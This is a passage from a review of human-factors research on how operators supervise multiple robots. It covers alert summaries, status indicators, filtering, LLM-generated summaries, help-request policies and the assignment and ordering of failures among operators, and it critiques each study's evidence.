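A new alert arrives about every seven seconds. The eleven "no progress" alerts add no information, because each comes 30 seconds after the same robot reported why it stopped. The most worrying alert, from robot 12, came first, so it is the first to scroll off the screen.

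A two-line summary could replace the list:

> Lift B probably stopped at about 12:04, but the fault is not confirmed. It affects 12 robots: 8 waiting at its doors, 3 stuck behind them, and robot 12, which may be inside. Two things are urgent: someone may be in the lift with robot 12, and robot 3's blood samples are due at 12:20. You can open all 30 alerts, the lift camera and robot 12's last image.

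This summary keeps the likely cause, the robots affected, the urgency, the uncertainty and a link to the evidence. Grouping the affected robots is harder than hiding the 28 unaffected ones, because only eight robots mentioned the lift. Robots 9, 10 and 11 reported another robot in the way, so the software has to infer that the robot blocking them is waiting for the lift. Robot 12 sent nothing, and its only connection to the lift is its last instruction, which was to enter it.

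To rank the alerts, the software has to look up each robot's delivery and deadline, because no alert mentions blood samples. A status indicator would turn twelve icons red on the map, most of them near lift B. An operator would see at a glance where the trouble was, but could not distinguish robot 12 from the others.

### Colours instead of numbers

Status indicators have produced some of the largest gains in how fast operators notice faults. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) redesigned a health display for simulated military drones in stages and tested each version on the same five experienced operators. The original display showed 13 health values for one drone as plain numbers. Operators compared each value with a paper checklist, on which the acceptable range changed with the stage of the flight. Checking one drone took five minutes,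 so a round of five drones took about 25 minutes.

The first redesign gave every value an indicator that turned orange as a warning when the value was about 5 per cent outside its normal range and red for a fault. It also showed all the drones' forms at once. Checking a drone now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults in about five seconds. Porat and colleagues then grouped the values into four categories, including engine and communication, and later replaced the four category indicators with a single icon for each drone on the map. Clicking the icon opened the full form. With single icons, operators managed 15 to 17 drones.

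None of these versions helped operators find the source of a fault, which still took 13 minutes on average. When Porat and colleagues added graphs of each value over time, operators found the source in under five minutes in 95 per cent of cases. However, they could supervise only about ten drones, because they spent more time investigating. An indoor operator might likewise spot a red icon immediately but still need the temperature history to learn that a wheel motor had been heating up for hours. Porat and colleagues add that graphs suit only mature systems, in which faults are fairly rare and each measure has a known link to its cause.

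All five operators used the versions in the same order, at least a month apart, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Operators took about three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route, and this barely changed over several versions. It fell to five seconds in the version that added an alert for that problem. The source of a fault also stayed hard to find until a version added the graphs. The limit of 15 to 17 drones is less trustworthy, since it comes from five people who had no work besides monitoring.

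A single indicator can also compress information too much. *Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the health bar from video games. The bar combined signs of trouble, such as rough ground and noisy laser readings, into a number between 0 and 1, and faded from green through amber to red as the number fell. Eight people guided one simulated robot through a rescue course, using waypoints or a joystick, while judging whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes matched.

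With the bar, people steered the robot by hand for 65 per cent of the time it was in poor health, compared with 45 per cent without the bar. The robot was in poor health for less of the run (62 per cent instead of 78), but this difference was not significant. Completion time and workload hardly changed. Accuracy on the shapes fell from 95 to 90 per cent, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to having one more thing on the screen to watch.

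Each condition also seems to have had its own course, so differences between the courses may explain part of these results. Participants knew what to do about red and green, but one commented that amber was confusing because it did not suggest any action. Three thought the colours sometimes did not match the robot's state. With one robot on the screen, a bar mostly repeats what an attentive person can already see. It would probably save more effort with twenty robots, because nobody can watch them all, but this pilot did not test that.

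### Hiding information and enlarging it

Filtering goes further than an indicator because it removes things from the screen. In *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, Butters, Jonasson and Pawar (2021) had 26 people, half of whom worked with robots professionally, supervise nine simulated robots in virtual reality. Participants had four minutes to find three robots with flat batteries, send others to charge them, and have two objects inspected, while keeping robots out of contaminated areas or cleaning them afterwards.

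The robots came with four layers of information, which were text labels, icons for type and battery level, lines showing planned paths, and shading over contaminated areas. Each person tried five displays:

- The baseline showed all four layers all the time.
- A slider on the left hand selected which layers to show.
- The layers changed with the user's own size. Users could shrink to see the details of one robot or grow into a giant to see the whole site.
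- Only nearby information was visible, and the visible distance grew with the user's size.
- The user's size controlled both the layers and the distance.

Filtering did not significantly improve how much of the task people completed. People ranked the unfiltered display best of the five, with an average rank of 2.2, where 1 is best. The slider averaged 3.3 and the combined filter 3.4, both significantly worse. Of the eleven people who commented on how much they could see, ten wanted to see as much as possible at once. One participant complained that filtering by distance took so much moving around that they could not survey the robots quickly.

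Butters and colleagues conclude that the unfiltered display did not contain enough information to overwhelm anybody. The experiment could therefore measure the drawbacks of filtering but not its possible benefits. The main drawback is that retrieving a hidden fact takes an extra action. Olsen and Wood's maze experiment had a similar result when people had to scroll around a small display. Filtering by distance also assumes that nearby things matter most. This may be true for someone walking through a building, but an operator's viewpoint has little to do with urgency, since the operator may be looking at the second floor when a robot gets stuck on the fourth.

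Another approach keeps everything on the screen and changes only how large each item appears. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Interaction Design of Remote Operator Interfaces*, studied a robot that patrols utility tunnels and photographs equipment with a camera on its arm. It is closer to an indoor patrol robot than the robots in most of the research, although the 17 participants controlled only one robot. The interface enlarged the view from a swivelling camera while the robot was travelling, then automatically enlarged the arm camera's view instead when the inspection began.

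With two live camera images, automatic enlarging cut the average time by 37 per cent and significantly reduced the load people reported. When a computer model of the scene replaced the swivelling camera's image, automatic enlarging increased the time by 20 per cent and also raised the reported load. Chen and colleagues suspect that people needed longer to understand the model and match it with the real scene, which looked slightly different. If so, a model that suddenly changes size would be especially hard to follow.

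The number of images also mattered. People did better with the two live views than with those views plus the model or with the arm camera alone. An extra picture of the same scene was a burden, while removing the only wide view took away information they needed. For an indoor operator, this suggests enlarging the view from the camera that faces the problem and leaving out duplicate views. It does not support automatically enlarging a map that no longer lines up with the floor.

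### Software that picks the important robot

Adjusting a filter takes the operator effort, so a designer may prefer software that chooses what to show. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (Roldán, Peña-Tapia et al., 2017) describes an interface that estimates each robot's relevance (its share of the mission's importance at that moment) and its risk of an accident. A person watched recordings of missions and rated both values over time. Neural networks then learned to predict these ratings from data such as position, speed and battery level.

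The 24 participants monitored recordings of two drones that looked for fires and intruders. On an ordinary screen, the predictive version selected the more relevant drone and showed a warning when the risk was high. In virtual reality, a spotlight followed the more relevant drone and smoke surrounded a drone at risk. The researchers paused each recording twice, blanked the screen and asked ten questions.

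| Interface | Workload, NASA-TLX (lower is better) | Situation awareness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 853 | 14.91 |
| Screen with predictions | 915 | 14.33 |
| Virtual reality | 638 | 16.25 |
| Virtual reality with predictions | 740 | 16.46 |

Predictions had no significant effect on workload or situation awareness, though average workload was slightly higher with them on both kinds of display. Three people complained about the amount of information on the predictive screen, even though the predictions were meant to spare them from searching through data. Roldán and colleagues think users needed training to interpret the new cues.

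Two drones are also few enough to watch without help, so automatic selection could save operators little searching. On missions they were not trained on, the networks picked the wrong drone as more relevant about 12 per cent of the time, judged against one person's opinion. With errors that frequent, operators would probably learn to check the other robots anyway.

The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that predictions are useless. Each person used only two of the four interfaces. Even for the study's main comparison, between virtual reality and the ordinary screen, Roldán and colleagues put the statistical power at 30 per cent, so the study had a 70 per cent chance of missing a real effect of the expected size.

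### When people prefer a display that doesn't help

Operators may not perform best with the interface they prefer, yet companies often choose one by asking operators which they like. In Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, 14 students worked in pairs to move six objects with nine simulated robots. They tried four displays: one with no extra information, one with labels above the robots, one with panels at the edges of the screen, and one with both.

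Participants ranked the fullest display highest, trusted it most and felt that it gave them the best information. However, their scores did not differ significantly between displays. Most pairs finished within the eight minutes allowed and improved with practice, so there was little room for any display to raise the score. The labels and panels may still have been useful, but the experiment doesn't show that they made anyone faster or more accurate.

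Participants reported the highest mental demand with no extra information and the lowest with labels. Showing operators something they already want to know, such as what a robot is doing, can reduce workload even though it adds to the screen. The panels at the edges were less popular, although they covered all the robots and the labels covered only those in view. Participants apparently valued having each fact next to the robot it described.

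Most participants in the health-bar pilot likewise preferred the bar. One said, "Without the health bar I had to actively use my brain". But average mental demand was 80.6 with the bar and 80.0 without it, on a scale up to 100. A company could still reasonably choose the display its operators like, since they look at it for eight hours, but their preference alone is no reason to expect each of them to supervise more robots.

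### What slow updates cost

Patel and colleagues tested whether less information is always better by varying how often a screen updated. Another 20 students each moved three objects with simulated robots, with gaps of zero to 2.5 seconds between updates. The researchers called these gaps "information loss". Each student worked at six settings, and the researchers used four orders to limit the effect of practice.

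Longer gaps between updates made the task slower and raised the workload. A gap of half a second caused little trouble, but gaps of two seconds or more were clearly worse on most measures. When updates were slow, people waited longer between commands, presumably to see what the last one had done, but they did not give fewer commands overall. Two students stopped their sessions early at the slowest settings, and eleven others reached the limit of their frustration at 2.5 seconds but carried on. Some reported a slight headache or tired eyes.

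The students then worked in pairs, with each person's screen updating every 0.25 or 2.25 seconds. They did best when both had fast updates. When only one did, the partner with slow updates understood less of what the robots were doing. One student preferred the slow screen, though, because it gave them more time to think.

The experiment shows that people wait, check and guess to make up for missing information, and this extra effort can cancel out the reading that a shorter display saves. It does not show that filtering raises workload, because a slowly updating screen delays everything, including the facts the operator most needs, while a good filter removes only what the operator does not need.

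Summaries can also go out of date. If the lift summary from 12:09 stays on the screen unchanged, the operator may plan a rescue for robot 3 at 12:13 even though a porter has already collected the samples. A summary should therefore show when it was last updated and what has changed. An operator steering a robot by hand needs the live picture, whatever the summary contains.

### Summaries written by language models

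A program with fixed rules could write the lift summary if its designer had foreseen lift failures. A large language model can also combine alerts that nobody has written a rule for, and draw on manuals and notes from past incidents. The most detailed results come from cloud services, the large computer systems behind games and office software, whose engineers face far more alerts than any robot operator. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the systems at one large internet company averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. Some systems produced tens of thousands a day without any failure.

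In their system, a smaller model filters these alerts before they reach a language model, because processing them all with the language model would be too slow and expensive. The researchers add an artificial alert that fires every minute, and the smaller model learns which real alerts tend to occur with it. An alert that is nearly always present resembles the artificial one, so the software treats it as noise. In tests on four services, this filtering removed between 93.8 and 95.5 per cent of alerts.

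The remaining alerts go to the language model in one-minute batches. For each alert, the software first retrieves related material from the company's documents, such as explanations of the alert and records of earlier incidents. The model then determines whether the batch requires action, and the engineer receives a report only if it does. The report contains up to five of the most relevant alerts, the likely root cause, an explanation, a proposed solution and links to the documents.

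On data from one service, the system correctly decided whether action was needed in 98.5 per cent of cases and identified the root cause in 90.5 per cent. Without the company's documents, the same language model identified the cause in 82.5 per cent. Two older methods without a language model were correct in 64.5 and 67 per cent. Two engineers rated the summaries 4.8 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on and 4.9 for relevance.

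These results are promising, but they measure only the summaries. Yu and colleagues did not report an experiment in which engineers fixed faults with and without them. The reduction in alerts is also easy to overrate. Keeping only the alerts already marked as severe removed about 84 to 85 per cent without any learning. The percentage also does not measure whether the summaries keep the information engineers need. Replacing the thirty lift alerts with one summary is a reduction of 97 per cent, even if the summary leaves out robot 12.

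Another part of the system proposes changes to alert rules to reduce the number of alerts they produce. Engineers accepted 375 of 1,174 proposals. In one service, they approved 40 of 50 proposals to remove duplicate rules, but only 28 of 100 to merge rules about similar problems. Deciding that two alerts repeat each other is apparently much easier than deciding that two different alerts belong together, and the lift example depends on the harder decision.

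A robot fleet would also provide less data to learn from. The twenty delivery robots in the earlier queueing example send fewer than 500 help requests a day, and a particular lift may fail only twice a year. Using the artificial alert indoors also carries a risk. If a robot has reported a doubtful position every minute for a week, the filter would treat those reports as noise, although the robot may need a new map.

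Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, propose using language models to help operators of underwater vehicles interpret alarms and logs, while conventional software keeps control of the vehicles. In a typical fault at sea, a sensor drops out, a program restarts and the connection weakens, and the operator has to work out which happened first and which were consequences. A language model could put the events in order and rank the possible explanations. Celi and colleagues warn that current models invent facts and handle cause and timing poorly, especially when reports arrive late or out of order.

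The paper suggests judging such tools by time to diagnosis, operator workload and the quality of the support, which are also the right measures for an indoor fleet. It is a proposal and includes no test with operators. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test with people who supervise several robots, so the cloud results are a reason to try summaries on an indoor fleet while keeping the raw alerts available.

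### How a summary can mislead

An omission is hard to notice because nothing on the screen points to it. Only one of the thirty lift alerts came from robot 12, so software that summarises whatever is most frequent would report a queue at the lift and leave out the possible passenger. To test for omissions, a company could stage incidents in which it knows the critical facts, include some facts that appear in just one alert, and count how many appear in the summary. It should then blank the screen and ask operators about those facts, since they may not have read everything in the summary. If a filter hides alerts without telling operators, somebody has to check a sample of the hidden alerts.

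A summary can also name the wrong cause. Eight robots got no reply from lift B. The lift may have stopped, or the data link between the lift and the robots' software may have failed while the lift kept carrying passengers. If the link failed, sending a technician to the motor room would waste time. A good test uses pairs of incidents with almost identical alerts but different causes, and checks whether the summary distinguishes them or at least gives both possibilities. Some tests should include two faults at once. If a spilled drink had stopped robot 9 shortly before the lift failed, software that groups alerts by time and place would probably attribute robot 9's stop to the lift as well.

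The average time saved can make such errors look unimportant. Suppose an operator needs five minutes to work through the thirty alerts but only 20 seconds to read the summary. If 9.5 per cent of summaries named the wrong cause, as in the cloud test, each wrong one would have to add 49 minutes of delay before the raw list was faster on average, even if the operator always found the right cause in the raw list. Summaries would easily be faster on average, but a wrong one might still leave a person in a lift for half an hour. Tests should therefore report the worst delays and the missed emergencies separately from the average.

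False confidence makes the other errors harder to catch. If the summary had said outright that lift B had stopped, the operator would have had less reason to open the camera. A company can test whether "probably" is informative by comparing how often statements with and without the word turn out to be right. If both are right 90 per cent of the time, the word doesn't help operators decide what to check. Yu and colleagues scored whether the root cause was right, which doesn't show whether the wrong summaries were worded more cautiously than the correct ones.

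Accurate wording helps only if operators respond to it. An experiment could show them the same incidents as a raw list, as grouped alerts and as a written summary, with a few deliberately wrong summaries among the good ones. It would mainly measure how long operators took to reach a correct diagnosis and how often they opened the evidence before acting. It would need enough alerts to overload operators who have only the raw list; the virtual-reality experiment had too few. It would also have to last long enough for operators to start trusting the summaries, because over-reliance is unlikely to appear in the first ten minutes.

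## Experiments on help requests and the assignment of operators

Filters and summaries help an operator who already has too many alerts. Designers can also reduce the load earlier, by changing when a robot asks for help, what information the request contains and who answers it.

### Requests instead of constant watching

Without help requests, an operator has to look at every robot to find the one that has stopped. If the robots report their own problems, the operator can spend that time on other work. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, where 30 people each supervised six simulated rescue robots in an office-like building. Their main task was to find victims in the camera pictures, but they also had to steer robots out of trouble.

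In one condition, operators had no alarms and had to spot stuck robots on the map or in small camera pictures. In another, a panel listed every robot with a problem. With the list, stuck robots waited a total of 933 seconds in a 15-minute session before the operator selected them, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms. Operators with the list were also quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view. However, they did not find more victims or cover more ground, and they reported about the same workload. A delivery fleet might benefit more, because shorter stops directly lead to earlier deliveries.

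People who rely on alarms might understand the scene less well when they get to it, but the evidence is contradictory. The researchers measured situation awareness by the time from selecting a robot to marking the victim on the map. Lewis and colleagues report that people with the full list of alarms were slower (17.6 seconds, against 14.9 without alarms). *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, a second paper by the same group on the same experiment, reports that they were faster.

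*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared help on request with full autonomy and teleoperation, using real robots in a mock-up of a home. A robot with an arm picked up rubbish and put it in a box on a second robot, which carried it to a collection point. A large language model planned the actions. Twelve people tried each method for 25 minutes, with six pieces of rubbish to collect.

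| Method | Pieces collected | Easy pieces | Difficult pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Help on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Full autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods that involved a person were significantly better than full autonomy, which never delivered a piece. The difference between help on request and teleoperation was not significant, but twelve participants are too few to show that the two are equal. Everyone also used teleoperation first, so practice may have improved the results for help on request. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

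A company can usefully compare the methods by the rubbish collected per minute of the operator's attention. Teleoperation occupies the operator for the whole 25 minutes. Help on request yielded 59 per cent as much rubbish, so it yields more per minute of attention if requests occupy the operator for less than 59 per cent of the time. Hasegawa and colleagues measured progress and workload, but not how long the operator was busy.

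### Failures that a robot does not notice

A robot can ask for help only if its software detects that something has gone wrong. In the rubbish experiment, the autonomous robot sometimes dropped an object without detecting the fall and kept searching for the object. Some of the software's tests were also weak. It counted a drive as successful if it could plan a path to the destination, even if the robot then got stuck. Hasegawa and colleagues did not examine in detail what happens when the software misjudges an action.

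A few unnoticed failures can cause much of the lost time. In the earlier example of 20 delivery robots, a robot that requests help loses about 4.5 minutes, including the wait. If one failure in twenty triggers no request and somebody discovers it an hour later, the average loss per failure rises to 7.5 minutes, and the unnoticed failures cause over two-fifths of all the lost time.

An operator who is watching the robot may not notice these failures either. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. In one tunnel, the robot mistakenly took a long route it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. The robot kept moving and nothing looked broken, and only a few people recognised and corrected the mistake.

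An indoor fleet therefore needs checks that do not depend on the robot's own diagnosis. The software could alert the operator when a delivery is ten minutes late, whatever status the robot reports, or when nobody on the ward has confirmed that the samples arrived. These checks would limit how long a fault goes unnoticed, though they would not identify it.

### When a robot should ask

The simplest rule for requesting help is a fixed time limit, as in the example of the parked bed. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used such a rule as a baseline for an exploring robot. The robot sent an alert when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. This kind of rule does not account for whether the robot is about to free itself or whether a person could help.

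Their alternative learns from records of earlier missions. Several times along the way, the software chooses between continuing alone and asking for help. It bases the choice on the robot's recent movement, the growth of the explored area, the time since the last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. During training, each choice earned a reward or a penalty:

| Choice | What followed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
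| Continue alone | The explored area grew | +1 |
| Continue alone | It did not grow | −1 |
| Ask, and the operator helps | The explored area grew | +6 to +11 |
| Ask, and the operator helps | It did not grow | −1 |
| Ask, and nobody helps | The robot made progress anyway | −1 |
| Ask, and nobody helps | The robot stayed stuck | +1 |

The exact reward for successful help depends on the increase in explored area:

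$$\text{reward} = 1 + \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\text{increase in area}}}$$

If the area is in square metres, an increase of 1 gives 8.3 and an increase of 5 gives 10.9. Larger increases add almost nothing more.

The software learned to estimate the total future reward of each choice, with later rewards counting for less, and made the choice with the higher estimate. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would achieve. The training records came from 134 simulated missions, so training did not disturb any real operators. Some choices were rare in these records, so the training method penalised optimistic estimates for them.

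A weakness of this reward when applied to fleets is that it does not penalize successful requests for help. A request that leads to slight progress earns six times as much as progress without help, even if the operator had to leave another robot waiting. This hardly matters with a single robot, but in a fleet the reward should also account for the delay that a request causes for other robots. Jiang and colleagues name competition between robots for the operator's attention as future work.

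The first experiments compared the methods in simulation, with artificial operators that answered immediately. When the operators behaved like experts, the area explored was 232 square metres with the learned policy, 224 with a simpler learning method that considers only the immediate reward, and 199 with the fixed rule. When they behaved like novices, the figures were 217, 206 and 190. The simpler method therefore achieved about three-quarters of the learned policy's improvement over the fixed rule with expert help, and about three-fifths with novice help. A company that found the learned policy hard to maintain might reasonably choose the simpler method.

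The researchers then tested the policy with 20 people, mostly novices, and one real four-legged robot. Each person supervised the robot for ten minutes without alerts, ten with the fixed rule and ten with the learned policy, in random order. During these sessions, the participants also checked whether the robot had identified objects correctly, which kept them from simply watching it.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
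|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload, NASA-TLX | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to significantly more exploration and lower workload than either alternative. Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts for the fixed rule, and seven and four for the learned policy, so most of the alerts it removed would not have helped. Recovery time did not differ significantly, and people did not trust the robot more or find the alerts more useful.

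Average workload was highest without alerts. Several participants said that alerts saved them from continually checking the robot, and one appreciated the help while verifying objects. Fewer alerts can therefore increase workload, since an operator who does not expect to be told about a problem has to keep looking for it.

The policy asked most often when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. This is sensible for exploration, but it could stop an indoor robot from asking for help when it is stuck. If remote operators have repeatedly failed to free robots from a cable on the floor, the software may learn that asking achieves little, even though the robot still needs help from somebody in the building. A delivery robot would also need a different reward, perhaps based on lateness, because it is not supposed to explore.

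### Early and late interventions

The best moment to ask also depends on how the operator behaves. *Influence of Operator Expertise* compared 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and 5 experienced operators. All participants watched the same recordings until they decided to intervene by placing a waypoint. The researchers then simulated the robot's behavior with that waypoint and compared it with the robot continuing alone.

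Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. They reacted to visible signs such as a robot stopping near a wall, while experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover. The robot explored more with help from intermediate or experienced operators than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Some novice interventions made the result worse, for instance by sending the robot into a narrow tunnel.

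Operators' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2, though 8 of the 27 people did not answer. A company that let its most confident operators intervene whenever they liked might get more bad interventions.

The differences between groups are less certain than the published statistics indicate. Only five people were experienced, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as coming from four different people.

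Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to decide when to step in. The researchers describe this preference as stronger among novices, although expertise had no significant effect on it. Explicit requests could also help novices leave the robot alone long enough to recover, if they trusted it to ask when it was really stuck. The expertise study did not test this because its robot never asked for help.

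### What a request should contain

When a robot asks for help, the operator has to understand what it needs. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, collected 446 help requests written by 62 people playing the part of a robot. Other people read the requests in a browser game and tried to carry them out. They could not ask questions, so the first message had to be sufficient.

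The study calls participants "experts" if their screen showed reference information, such as the names of robot parts, and "novices" if they did the same task without it, regardless of experience. Among the 321 requests with results from both groups, experts succeeded with 76.9 per cent and novices with 60.1 per cent. The people who wrote the requests had been told what a reader might not know, but many requests still left out information that novices needed. The size of the difference is uncertain, because a separate comparison of each reader's overall success rate was not statistically significant.

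The gap varied greatly between tasks. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that both groups had the same odds of success.

| Task | Information novices lacked | Expert odds of success relative to novices |
|---|---|---|
| Connect two robot parts | Names of the parts | 12.9 |
| Find a room, then connect parts | Names of rooms and parts | 8.0 |
| Drive a robot to a goal | Which key did what | 2.3 |
| Find and fetch an object | Names of rooms and objects | 1.4 (not significant) |

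Ekpo and colleagues suggest that the gap depends partly on whether people can find the missing information for themselves. Somebody looking for an object could enter a room and see its name, but exploring would not reveal which part was the "Vornak". Novices succeeded 7.3 per cent of the time when repair requests contained only such invented names, and 57.9 per cent of the time when requests also described the parts' colour or shape. Experts did at least as well with these descriptions as with names alone. However, the people writing the requests chose their own wording, so those who added descriptions may have written better requests in other ways too.

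In a hospital, the information a robot's help request should include depends on who receives it. A remote operator probably knows what a cart latch looks like but not where "the old dialysis entrance" is, while the nurse whom the operator phones knows the entrance but may never have heard of the latch. The software could therefore send the operator a map position and the nurse a description such as "the red lever under the left side of the cart".

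Novices reported a higher average workload than experts (47.4 versus 37.7). In both groups, people who rated a request as clearer tended to report lower workload (the correlation was −0.68 for novices and −0.60 for experts).

This correlation does not show that clearer wording caused the lower workload. People rated both clarity and workload after each attempt, and someone who had struggled with the controls may have blamed the message. An easy task could also make its request seem clear and the work seem light. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people with the same information to receive a clear or unclear version of the same request.

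Language models can write the help requests, but experts still follow them more successfully than novices do. Three models wrote 24 requests for the same game, and 70 people tried to follow them. Experts succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time and novices 57.5 per cent. In every task, novices did better on average with these requests than with human-written ones, but the researchers collected the two sets of results separately. Each model wrote a single version for both groups, so the test does not show whether a model could adapt its wording when told about the reader.

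Operators can also respond to a request in the wrong way. In the rubbish experiment, the operator reported each repair in writing, and the language model used the report to plan its next actions. Some participants wrote instructions when they needed to take over the robot's arm. Hasegawa and colleagues think this contributed to the poor results with difficult objects. A request should therefore also make clear what kind of response the robot can use.

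### Who should answer

When a company has several operators, sending each request to whoever is free wastes time if that person cannot solve the problem. Genua and colleagues developed a method called adaptive robotic failure allocation (ARFA), which scores every operator for each new failure and assigns the failure to the operator with the highest score.

The software first compares the failure with each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, all on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts without knowing anything about an operator and narrows its estimates after each success or failure. An operator who clearly meets a requirement gets 1 for it, one who clearly does not gets 0, and uncertain cases fall in between. The average of these three values is the operator's ability for that failure. The score also includes urgency, the operator's past speed and the operator's share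 of all the repair time so far:

$$\text{score} = \text{ability} \times \left(\frac{\text{urgency} \times (1 + \text{past speed})}{1 + \text{urgency}} - \text{share of repair time}\right)$$

Past speed is 1 minus the operator's average repair time divided by a fixed limit, such as 100 seconds. An invented example shows how urgency can change the assignment:

| | Remote operator | Local operator |
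|---|---|---|
| Ability for this failure | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average repair time | 65 s | 30 s |
| Share of repair time so far | 40% | 60% |
| Score if urgency is 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Score if urgency is 0.2 | −0.14 | −0.32 |

The urgent failure goes to the faster local operator. The other goes to the remote operator, who has done less of the work.

When the formula gives negative scores, as in the last row, a lower ability raises the score because it brings the product closer to zero. If two operators had the same speed and workload, the software would therefore give some non-urgent failures to the less capable one. A company that adopted the method should first exclude anyone who cannot solve the problem. It should also check who is currently busy, because the workload term covers only past repair time.

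In simulation, with one remote and one local operator, ARFA raised the share of failures resolved in time to 95 per cent, from 78 per cent under random assignment. The remote operator's success rate rose from 55 to 82 per cent. The local operator resolved every assigned failure in time under both methods, but this was guaranteed because local repairs took at most 50 seconds, which was also the strictest time limit.

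Genua and colleagues then tested ARFA with 20 people in pairs. The researchers staged failures while a real nursing robot fetched medicines. Both people in each pair solved Sudoku puzzles until the robot needed help from one of them.

| Measure | Random assignment | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in failures | 313 s | 258 s |
| Time to complete the task | 633 s | 572 s |
| Failures resolved in time | 69% | 85% |
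| Difference between the two people's repair times | 132 s | 34 s |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in Sudokus. However, random assignment is easy to beat because it ignores what each person can do. The researchers did not test a simple rule, such as sending physical problems to the local person and everything else to whoever is free, which might have done nearly as well.

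The more even workload also has a drawback. The success rates suggest that the remote person spent longer on repairs than the local person under both methods. If so, the totals imply that the local person's repair time rose from about 90 to 112 seconds. A few extra interruptions made no measurable difference to Sudoku, but a nurse in the middle of a medication round may find it harder to stop. For an indoor fleet, a minute of a nurse's time should probably count for more in the score than a minute of the remote operator's.

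### Which request comes first

When several robots are waiting for the same operator, the software can show the operator all the requests or choose the next one. Answering the shortest requests first reduces the average wait. Suppose that three requests arrive almost together and need 10, 2 and 1 minutes of work, in that order. They wait an average of 7.3 minutes if the operator answers them in order of arrival, but 1.3 minutes if the operator answers the shortest first. However, a long request may wait indefinitely if short ones keep arriving.

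Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested whether people benefit from this order. In their first experiment, described above, a third condition showed alarms one at a time, in order of arrival. All the repairs were equally difficult, so the order should not have mattered. Yet stuck robots waited a total of 1,120 seconds in this condition, compared with 933 seconds when people saw the full list and chose for themselves. However, the researchers report a significant difference only between the full list and no alarms.

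In the second experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots whose problems took different times to repair. A robot that had lost its position on the map took longest, while one caught on an obstacle was among the quickest. Requests appeared either as a full list, one at a time in order of arrival, or one at a time with the shortest repair first.

| Measure | Full list | Order of arrival | Shortest first |
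|---|---|---|---|
| Victims missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Victims marked wrongly | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Distance travelled by the robots | 321 m | 293 m | 310 m |
| Total time from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 s | 583 s | 478 s |

Operators resolved more failures when they saw the full list of requests or received the shortest repair first than when they received requests in order of arrival. The shortest-first queue did not beat the full list, although queueing theory had predicted it would. Operators with the full list missed the most victims and felt the most frustrated, perhaps because choosing a robot took attention away from the cameras. Those who received requests in order of arrival missed the fewest victims but made the most marking errors. The number of victims found and the distance travelled did not differ significantly between the methods.

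Lewis and colleagues considered why people gained so little from having the software choose the robot. The software might have sent them to a distant robot, where they had to learn new surroundings, while people choosing for themselves might have picked one nearby. The measured distances between successive robots did not support this explanation. In the first experiment, people with the full list moved about as far as those who received alarms in order of arrival, and in the second, the distances did not differ significantly between the three methods. Another possibility is that switching is easier when people choose for themselves when to switch and to which robot, but the experiments did not test this directly.

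The single-request queues also hid every other problem until the operator had dealt with the current one, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of recommending an order from the effect of hiding the other requests. An indoor system could highlight the most pressing request and leave the others visible. It should also rank requests by more than repair time, because a robot carrying urgent blood samples may have a problem that takes ten minutes to fix.

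### Two people for twelve robots

Operators can also divide the work by type instead of by robot. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots that are learning to handle objects. A floor operator walks among the robots, watches for mistakes and puts objects back in place. When a robot needs help, the floor operator presses a key on a portable keyboard. A teleoperator with a virtual-reality headset then receives that robot's camera view and takes control.

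Dividing the work between a teleoperator and a floor operator saves the teleoperator from walking between robots and resetting objects. It also simplifies training, because the floor operator does not need to learn to guide a robot's arm well, which can take weeks or months. The floor operator also sees the robots for long periods and learns where they tend to fail.

This arrangement helps with failures that robots do not recognise. Each time the floor operator calls for a takeover, the system saves the robot's view as an example of trouble. A smaller model learns from these examples to predict when help will be necessary, and it can also trigger a takeover. However, because it learns from failures that the floor operator noticed, it would probably miss types of mistakes that people regularly overlook.

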